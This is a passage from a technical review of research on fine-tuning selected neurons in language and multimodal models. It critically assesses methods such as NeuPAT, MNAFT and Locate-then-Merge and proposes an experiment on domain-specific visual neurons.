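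Ji and colleagues compare keystone tuning only with full fine-tuning, so LoRA or tuning 90 random neurons might have worked as well. They suggest that the method works through tiny recalibrations, because the average change in the keystone weights was about 5,000 times smaller than under full fine-tuning. That figure may be an artefact of measuring the change over blocks of weights. If those blocks included frozen neurons, the average would be tiny even if the trained neurons changed a lot.

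Training a few dozen neurons probably helped the model use abilities it already had, perhaps partly by teaching it to give the final answer in the required format. So few neurons can't have stored much new mathematics.

The result weakens the case for specialisation because a gain from training "maths neurons" on maths no longer shows that their specialisation caused the gain. The simplest alternative explanation is that training fewer weights does less damage to the model's existing abilities. That would explain why restricted methods so often beat full fine-tuning on general tests, but not why training random neurons worked so badly in two of the studies above.

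Activity could explain that, because a neuron learns from a text only to the extent that it is active on it, and steadily active neurons receive a training signal from almost every example. Keystone neurons have high average activations and low variation. Wu and colleagues also select for low variation, so the two sets may well overlap. Language neurons would then fail on English data because they are mostly inactive there. This explanation is plausible but unproven, since the optimiser can partly compensate for weak signals by taking larger steps. Researchers could test it by matching random neurons to the selected ones by average activation as well as by layer, and checking whether any advantage remains.

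### What ordinary medical fine-tuning changes

Specialised training might also create or strengthen domain neurons without any mask. *Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (October 2025) tested for this by running 100 million tokens of medical articles through each of eight Llama, Qwen and Phi models. Each family included a version fine-tuned for medicine.

The researchers expected the medical versions to have more active neurons, but the proportion in each layer was nearly the same as in the other versions from the same family. The same neurons also tended to be active. The researchers measured this by writing each layer as a string of ones (active neurons) and zeros (inactive neurons) and counting the edits needed to turn one version's string into the other's. The count was small in every layer.

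This measure allows insertions and deletions, so it can understate a change. For example, 01010101 and 10101010 differ in all eight positions, but deleting the first digit and adding a 0 at the end turns the first string into the second. Counting the positions that differ would have been simpler and more accurate. The study also counts a neuron as active whenever its gate is above zero, so a neuron that became ten times as strong would look unchanged. It is still reasonable to conclude that medical training mostly reused existing neurons, particularly since the weights remained very similar.

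Similar weights could result from tiny changes to many neurons or from changes to only a few, and other evidence suggests many tiny changes. When Ji and colleagues fine-tuned all of Llama 8B on maths, the average change was 0.00027 for keystone weights and 0.00025 for the rest. Wu and colleagues found a similarly small difference between their selected neurons and the others in Qwen. Optimisers tend to even out step sizes, which partly explains these small differences, but ordinary fine-tuning doesn't concentrate its changes in the neurons these methods choose.

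In the medical study, fine-tuning mainly added new directions to the feedforward layers and amplified existing ones in the attention heads. This is a reason to train feedforward weights when a model needs to learn a new domain, but it doesn't identify which neurons to train.

### Choosing training data by neuron activity

Neuron recordings can also help to choose what a model trains on. Several of the researchers behind *Neuron-Guided Fine-Tuning* had published a paper on neuron-aware data selection in March 2026, and the later method includes a version of the idea. It scores each training example by the average activation of the selected neurons:

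$$S = \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i \in N} m_i$$

where $N$ is the set of selected neurons. It then ranks the examples and keeps those in the middle. To keep 10% of 10,000 examples, it would take roughly those ranked from 4,500 to 5,500. The examples that activate the neurons most are left out, because extreme scores may come from faulty or unusual data.

Wu and colleagues tested this with ordinary full fine-tuning on 10% of the data, so the choice of examples was the only thing that varied:

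| Model and task | Random examples | Best existing method | Chosen by neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, maths | 80.8 | 82.9 | 83.3 |
| Qwen, biomedicine | 36.9 | 38.6 | 39.6 |
| Llama, maths | 69.7 | 74.2 | 73.3 |
| Llama, biomedicine | 34.8 | 36.6 | 37.8 |

The gains over random examples are useful, but those over existing methods are small and inconsistent. Speed is the clearer advantage, because the method runs each example through the model only once and needs no gradients. It was about 20 to 26 times faster than the slowest alternative. Fine-tuning only the selected neurons on the chosen 10% of examples gave Qwen 85.1% on maths, about the same as full fine-tuning on all the data, in 21% of the time.

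Selecting particular neurons seems to account for only part of the benefit. Scoring examples with every feedforward neuron instead of the selected ones lowered results by 0.6 to 1.0 points. Much of the benefit may come from leaving out unusual examples. If so, ranking all the examples by length or by the model's prediction error, and again keeping the middle, might work nearly as well.

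## Can neuron findings guide the training of multimodal models?

Teaching a language model to process images often makes it worse at text. In *Locate-then-Merge*, Yu and Ananiadou (2025) compared the original Llama 3 with the version inside a LLaVA-NeXT model. Llama 3 averaged 62.9% on seven text benchmarks before visual training and 57.1% afterwards. Putting the original Llama 3 back into the multimodal model undid the damage to its language but lowered its average on six image benchmarks from 64.8% to 48.6%. The multimodal model therefore needs some of the changes that visual training makes to Llama 3.

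Research on specialised neurons suggests a compromise. If some neurons matter mainly for text, training could protect them and let the others adapt to images.

### NeuPAT: four roles for neurons

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *NeuPAT*, tried this with Qwen3-4B, a small language model, and a separate image encoder. They first trained only the adapter that connects the two, and then the whole model on LLaVA-NeXT's visual instruction data. Between these stages, they sorted the language model's feedforward neurons:

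1. Run 2,048 text prompts and 2,048 prompts with images through the model. The text prompts include code, maths and general instructions.
2. Score every neuron twice, once on each set of prompts.
3. In each layer, find the smallest set of neurons that accounts for 80% of the total text score, and do the same for the image score.
4. Assign each neuron a role according to which of the two sets it belongs to.

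The score multiplies the length of a neuron's output vector by the neuron's typical activation. Except for the averaging over tokens, it is Zhou and colleagues' RAMP score applied to a dense model.

In this invented layer of four neurons, the text scores and the image scores both add up to 10, so each set must account for at least 8:

| Neuron | Text score | Image score | Member of | Role | Treatment in training |
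|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | Text set | Language | Frozen |
| B | 3 | 5 | Both sets | Shared | Restrained |
| C | 1 | 3 | Image set | Multimodal | Free to change |
| D | 1 | 1 | Neither set | Reserve | Free to change |

To restrain the shared neurons, Jin and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

$$R = \sum_{\text{shared}} \left[\lambda\,\lVert W - W_0\rVert^2 + \lambda\,\bigl(1-\cos(v, v_0)\bigr)\right]$$

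$W$ is a neuron's incoming weights, $v$ is its output vector, and the subscript 0 marks their values before training. The first term discourages changes in what activates the neuron. The second discourages changes in the direction of the output vector but allows its length to change. $\lambda$ is set to 0.1.

About 45% of neurons were shared, 20% were language neurons, 20% were multimodal and 15% were in reserve. The text set and the image set therefore each contained about 65% of a typical layer. Two unrelated sets of that size would share 42% of the layer's neurons, so the actual overlap was only slightly larger than chance. That is encouraging, because the method would have few specialised neurons to use if the same neurons ranked highest on both kinds of prompt. As with RAMP's top sets, though, the roles depend on a cut-off, so a neuron can count as a language neuron even if its two scores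 are almost equal.

The results were good:

| Method | Average on 11 language benchmarks | Average on 5 image benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 48.99 | – |
| Ordinary tuning | 43.92 | 60.98 |
| LoRA | 45.82 | 58.07 |
| Locate-then-Merge | 45.23 | 60.98 |
| WINGS, which adds separate modules for text and images | 46.22 | 62.17 |
| NeuPAT | 49.06 | 61.05 |

The language average returned to its original level, but some abilities did not. On MATH-500, a test of harder maths, the score fell from 64.6 to 50.4 with ordinary tuning, and NeuPAT brought it back only to 56.4. The score on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 47.8 before visual training to 53.9 after training with NeuPAT. This gain offset about three-quarters of the remaining 8.2-point loss on MATH-500 in the average.

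The paper's introduction gives the damage from ordinary tuning as a 39.8% drop, while the averages above fell by only about 10%. The larger figure matches the average relative drop on the four benchmarks that fell most. The abstract's claim that NeuPAT recovers 94.5% of the lost ability matches the average over all six language models tested, with recovery in individual models ranging from 80% to 111%.

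The five other models had between 0.6 and 14 billion parameters. NeuPAT raised their language averages by 2.6 to 5.2 points compared with ordinary tuning, and four of the five image averages hardly changed. The fifth, for Llama 3.1 8B, rose by 3.3 points because one benchmark went from 26.7 to 45.0, while the other four fell slightly on average.

### Did the choice of neurons matter?

Jin and colleagues also assigned the four roles at random, keeping the number of neurons in each role the same. This control tests directly whether the scores are useful, and few studies of multimodal training include anything like it. They ran it on three language and three image benchmarks, along with two simpler alternatives:

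| Treatment of the neurons | Language | Images |
|---|---|---|
| All free to change (ordinary tuning) | 49.58 | 72.12 |
| All frozen | 55.60 | 69.55 |
| All restrained | 53.27 | 70.79 |
| Random roles | 50.34 | 70.60 |
| NeuPAT's roles | 54.41 | 72.73 |

NeuPAT's roles beat random ones by 4.1 points on language and 2.1 on images. Most of the language gap comes from bAbI, a set of questions about short invented stories, where random roles scored 1.9 and NeuPAT's scored 10.7. Without bAbI, the language gap is 1.7 points. The bAbI scores probably reflect answer format more than reasoning, since the much larger Qwen2.5-14B scored only 1.2 before any visual training. The image gap is more convincing because NeuPAT was ahead on all three benchmarks, by 1.2 to 2.7 points.

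Freezing every neuron preserved language better than NeuPAT did, by 1.2 points, but did 3.2 points worse on images. It's a reasonable choice for someone who cares mostly about text. Restraining every neuron was worse than NeuPAT on both language and images.

Jin and colleagues also changed the role of one neuron group at a time. When they allowed the language neurons to change, the language average fell from 54.4 to 51.5 and the image average fell slightly. When they froze the multimodal neurons as well as the language neurons, the image average fell from 72.7 to 70.5 and the language average stayed the same. The two groups are about the same size, so the benefit for language depends on which neurons are frozen, not just how many.

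The margin of error in these comparisons is hard to judge because the paper gives only one score for each treatment, and the random control covers only one of the six models. NeuPAT's score on MATH-500 varied between 52.0 and 56.4 depending on the number of probe prompts. Even freezing all the neurons changed the score on a programming benchmark from 65.8 to 67.1. If the whole language model was frozen, this difference would be noise, because the model's answers to text questions should not have changed. If only the feedforward neurons were frozen, the attention layers kept learning and could have changed the score.

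Jin and colleagues call the roles "response-based functional approximations rather than causal explanations", which is fair. The scores measure how much a neuron adds to the residual stream, and a neuron can add a lot on text without being necessary for processing text. For training, the approximation seems good enough. Their work is the best evidence so far that measurements of individual neurons can improve the training of a multimodal model, although the measurements compare text with images rather than different visual domains.

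### Translation with images

In *MNAFT*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2026) train models to translate text inside pictures, such as the writing on a product package. They score each neuron by the size of its activation times its gradient, averaged over examples. They select the highest-scoring layers in both the encoder and the language model, then calculate how much each neuron's score varies between translation tasks. They classify neurons with low variance as general and those with high variance as specific. Training on a language pair changes the general neurons and those specific to that pair.

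The variance threshold puts every neuron in one of two classes. Unless an earlier step removes some neurons, the method therefore freezes only the neurons specific to other language pairs and the layers it didn't select. This would restrict training much less than updating only a small set of specialised neurons.

MNAFT averaged a BLEU score of 49.5 over six translation tasks with Qwen2.5-VL-3B, compared with 44.6 for full fine-tuning and 42.8 for LoRA. On the e-commerce images, MNAFT training took 7.0 hours instead of 9.2 and used less than a quarter of the memory that full fine-tuning needed. MNAFT also scored higher than both methods in two larger models, on a measure that gives credit for synonyms.

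One reason to doubt the size of the gain is that Li and colleagues selected the neurons using the same 100 examples per task on which they tested the finished models. They argue that this causes no leakage because no weights change during selection. But the gradients depend on the correct translations, so the test answers influenced which weights the method trained. Full fine-tuning and LoRA did not have this advantage. Selecting the neurons with 100 training examples would have avoided the problem without requiring more computation.

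The second reason is that two of the methods compared sound identical but scored differently. One is full fine-tuning, and the other is a version of MNAFT that trains all neurons in all layers of the encoder and language model. On the e-commerce images, full fine-tuning had a BLEU score of 51.4 and the MNAFT version had 45.8. On another dataset, the MNAFT version scored higher, with 53.3 against 50.3. If two apparently identical methods can differ by three to six points, an average gain of five points is less impressive than it looks.

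Wei, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *LLaVA-NeuMT*, work on a different problem, translating English captions into six languages with the picture as a clue. The picture can show, for example, whether "bank" means a riverbank or a financial institution. Their selection begins with ordinary fine-tuning. They then compare each layer's activations before ($X^A$) and after ($X^B$):

$$R = \frac{(X^A \cdot X^B)^2}{\lVert X^A\rVert^2\,\lVert X^B\rVert^2}$$

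A value near 1 means that fine-tuning hardly changed the direction of the activations. The method keeps the layers with the lowest values, where the direction changed most. "Layer" seems to mean a smaller component than usual, because 40% of the layers is 108. Within these layers, Wei and colleagues classify neurons much as Li and colleagues do, by the variance of the product of activation and gradient, and train one specific neuron for every nine general ones. They also count parts of the attention matrices as neurons.

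| Method | Average BLEU, M3-Multi30K | Average BLEU, M3-AmbigCaps |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 53.3 | 58.0 |
| Selected neurons in 40% of layers | 53.4 | 58.3 |
| Selected neurons in 80% of layers | 54.3 | 59.7 |

Matching ordinary fine-tuning with far fewer trained weights is useful, but it doesn't save much computation overall, because choosing the layers requires fine-tuning the whole model first. The choice of neuron type also made little difference. With every layer included, training both types gave a BLEU score of 54.1, training only the specific neurons gave 53.7, and training only the general neurons gave 53.3. Wei and colleagues conclude that the general neurons matter more, although training the specific neurons scored slightly higher in this comparison.

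Neither study trained an equal number of randomly chosen neurons for comparison, so the gains could come from training fewer weights, choosing good layers or choosing good neurons.

### Adjusting weights after visual training

The method that Yu and Ananiadou propose repairs a multimodal model's language without further training. It starts from the difference between the weights after and before visual training, and decides which parts of that difference to keep:

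1. For each neuron, add up the absolute changes in all its weights.
2. Cancel or shrink most of the individual weight changes throughout the model.
3. For the neurons with the largest totals, restore the original changes, or scale up the remaining ones until their total is what it was.
4. Add the result to the weights of the original language model.

Suppose a neuron's four weights changed by 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, a total absolute change of 1.0. If step 2 keeps only the first two changes, the total falls to 0.7. Rescaling multiplies them by 1/0.7, which gives about 0.57 and −0.43 and brings the total back to 1.0.

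The idea behind this is that the neurons that changed most have learned to handle images, while the many small changes elsewhere mainly harm language. Yu and Ananiadou do find that a few neurons changed far more than the rest. The benefit of singling them out is small, however:

| Language model inside the multimodal model | Llama 3, text | Llama 3, images | Llama 3, overall | Mistral, overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
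| After visual training | 57.14 | 64.76 | 60.95 | 59.23 |
| Original, put back | 62.91 | 48.63 | 55.77 | 44.71 |
| Every change shrunk equally | 61.39 | 63.90 | 62.65 | 60.01 |
| Best version with selected neurons | 61.89 | 63.90 | 62.90 | 60.27 |

Task arithmetic, a standard method that shrinks every change by the same factor, achieves most of the improvement. Selecting neurons adds another 0.25 points in both models. Yu and Ananiadou tested five versions of their method. Only two beat task arithmetic in Llama 3, and only one beat the best existing method in Mistral. The claim that the method consistently outperforms other methods therefore applies only to its best version.

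The effect was much larger in one example, ScienceQA, a set of school science questions. With its original language model put back, the model got nothing right. Keeping a sparse selection of weight changes raised its accuracy to 7%, and then restoring the changes in the neurons that had changed most raised it to 52.6%. Those neurons clearly carry changes that the model needs to answer. But a score of zero on multiple-choice questions is worse than guessing, and many of the failures were refusals, such as a statement that the model couldn't see the image, or answers that weren't among the options. Restoring the changes may have helped the model respond to a question with a picture as much as it helped the model see. The main experiments also don't test the effect of restoring the changes in an equal number of random neurons.

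Weights can also move in the opposite direction, from a text-only model that is good at maths to a multimodal one. *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference* pairs models with similar architectures, such as Qwen2.5-Math and Qwen2.5-VL. It looks for neurons whose removal noticeably changes the output on every reasoning prompt in both models, and moves the multimodal model's weights towards the text model's only there:

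$$\tilde{W} = W_{\text{multi}} + \beta\,\bigl(M \odot \Delta^{(r)}\bigr) \qquad \Delta = W_{\text{text}} - W_{\text{multi}}$$

The mask $M$ ensures that only the shared neurons' weights change. The term $\Delta^{(r)}$ is a low-rank approximation of the difference between the two models, and $\beta$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how far the weights move.

Most of these shared neurons are not feedforward neurons. The paper also counts rows and columns of the attention matrices as neurons, and the shared ones are concentrated in the key matrices, which help determine which positions receive attention. The result is therefore only limited evidence about how feedforward layers specialise.

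The transfer raised two scores on MathVista, a test of maths with pictures, by averages of 1.7 and 2.0 points across five multimodal models. Most of the gains came from two Qwen models. Perception scores barely changed. On ScienceQA, one model improved from 52.5% to 75.1% and another from 25.9% to 40.5%, while the other three changed by less than one point. On a difficult multiple-choice exam, one model went from 0% to 18.6%. As with the ScienceQA example above, such a low starting score suggests the model wasn't giving usable answers, so part of the improvement may come from better formatting.

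The paper calls the shared neurons "both necessary and specific" to inference, its word for multi-step reasoning. The ablations support only "necessary". Zeroing the neurons reduced every score in three models to zero, including scores on simple yes-or-no questions about whether an object is in a picture. Every task tested depends on these neurons, much like the "keystone neurons" that Ji and colleagues found in text models.

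This also raises a question about the paper's mathematical argument for the mask. The argument shows that changing only the shared neurons harms the model less than merging all the weights, but it assumes the model is at least as sensitive to changes in the other weights. The ablations suggest it is less sensitive to them, although setting a neuron to zero is a much larger change than the small ones the argument covers. A simpler test would be to transfer the same number of random neurons, which the paper uses only in the ablations.

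### Pruning and unlearning

Neuron scores can also guide what to remove from a model. In *Unveiling Multimodal Processing*, Wu and colleagues found that pruning experts according to their activity on different modalities worked much better than pruning random ones. Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, use pruning to make a model forget private information. With existing methods, a model often stops answering questions about a person when it sees their photograph but still answers them from text alone. Their method removes neurons that score highly on the data to be forgotten and low on the data to be kept, and it reduced both kinds of answer more evenly. It may still miss neurons that store the information for both kinds of question. Such neurons might be equally active with and without the picture, and three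 of the method's four measures would score them zero because they compare activity in those two cases.

### Training on neurons for a visual domain

All these methods select neurons by modality, language or task. No published study appears to have trained a multimodal model using individual neurons selected for a visual domain such as medicine or remote sensing. Huo and colleagues identified candidate neurons for five visual domains but did not use them for training.

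The closest work uses whole experts rather than individual neurons. In *Harnessing Domain Specialists in Multimodal Mixture-of-Experts for Efficient Adaptation*, Marsili, Kang and colleagues (2026) look for experts that specialise in maths, medicine or remote sensing without running any images through the model. The router sends a token to an expert when the token's vector lines up with that expert's router weights. They therefore multiply these weights by the unembedding matrix to rank words, then have the model judge whether the top ten relate to the domain. An expert counts as a specialist if at least nine do.

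This method applies vocabulary projection to an expert's input rather than its output. In one layer of Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, it found 23 experts for medicine, 44 for maths and 34 for remote sensing. It worked fairly well: in six sets of questions about images, each domain mostly used the matching experts, although the pattern was weaker for maths on text tokens.

They then trained the selected experts on the three domains in sequence and froze the feedforward weights of the other experts. This method matched or beat full fine-tuning while updating between 21.7% and 47.0% of the model's parameters, and it trained four times as fast on average. It also outperformed LoRA and trained 2.9 times as fast.

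This result is promising for training on visual domains, but it may not carry over to neurons in dense models. An expert contains hundreds of neurons, and the router has already separated the inputs. If the router never sends medical images to a certain expert, training on them leaves that expert's weights unchanged even if the expert isn't frozen. In a dense model, every neuron processes every token, so separating the domains depends entirely on which neurons are selected.

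Marsili and colleagues also found a reason to expect more specialisation for visual domains than for academic subjects. They compared each image patch's vector inside the model with the vectors most similar to it. The similar vectors came from the same dataset more often than they shared the patch's colour or position in the picture. For text, the most similar vectors tended to share a part of speech more than a dataset. Armstrong and colleagues' failure to find neurons for academic subjects in text therefore doesn't rule out neurons for medical images. Image quality or style could explain some of the similarity within a dataset, but two separate collections of medical images also ended up close together, as did two collections of satellite images.

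Features learned from everyday photographs may be of little use in a specialised domain. *NeuronEye* (2026) adjusts a vision-language model using features from a sparse autoencoder, which it calls neurons. The autoencoder was trained on VQAv2, a dataset of everyday scenes. On a medical test, the method lowered accuracy from 65.3% to 63.1%. The paper suggests that future work build separate sets of features for fields such as medical imaging.

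### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would need only a dense multimodal model and two visual domains, such as medical and satellite images:

1. Divide each domain's data into separate parts for selecting neurons, training and testing, and use the same question formats in both domains.
2. Select an equal number of neurons for each domain with a score that compares domains and requires a minimum level of activity. Measure it only at image positions, so that medical words in the questions don't count.
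3. Train separate copies of the model on medical images, changing only the medical neurons in one copy and only the satellite neurons in another. Do the same with satellite images.
4. For comparison, train random neurons from the same layers with similar average activity, the most active neurons regardless of domain, and LoRA with the same number of weights.
5. Choose the learning rate separately for each method, and repeat every run with several random seeds.

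The important comparison is between the medical and satellite neurons. Suppose training produced these gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Neurons trained | Gain on medical images | Gain on satellite images |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | 8 | 5 |
| Satellite | 6 | 3 |

A study that looked only at medical images would conclude that medical neurons are the right ones to train for medicine, because they gained two points more. But they also gained two points more on satellite images. They are simply easier to train, perhaps because they are more active. To separate this from a benefit of specialisation, one can add up each set's advantage in its own domain:

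$$S = (G_{MM} - G_{SM}) + (G_{SS} - G_{MS})$$

The first letter shows which neurons were trained (medical or satellite) and the second shows the domain of the training and test images. In the table, $S = (8 - 6) + (3 - 5) = 0$, so specialisation made no difference. If the satellite neurons had gained 7 points on satellite images instead of 3, $S$ would be 4, and matching the neurons to the domain would have helped.

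The tests would have to be much larger than usual for this field. A test with 200 questions has a standard error of about 3.5 points, which could easily hide an effect of this size. Using 2,500 questions reduces the standard error to one point.

The same runs could show whether selecting neurons protects other abilities. Researchers would test each copy on questions about everyday photographs and on several text benchmarks, before and after training. Methods that learn less usually forget less, so they should compare copies that have made the same gain on medical images. If training the medical neurons produces that gain with less loss of other abilities than LoRA or training the matched random neurons, it would be worth doing even if it never leads to a higher medical score.
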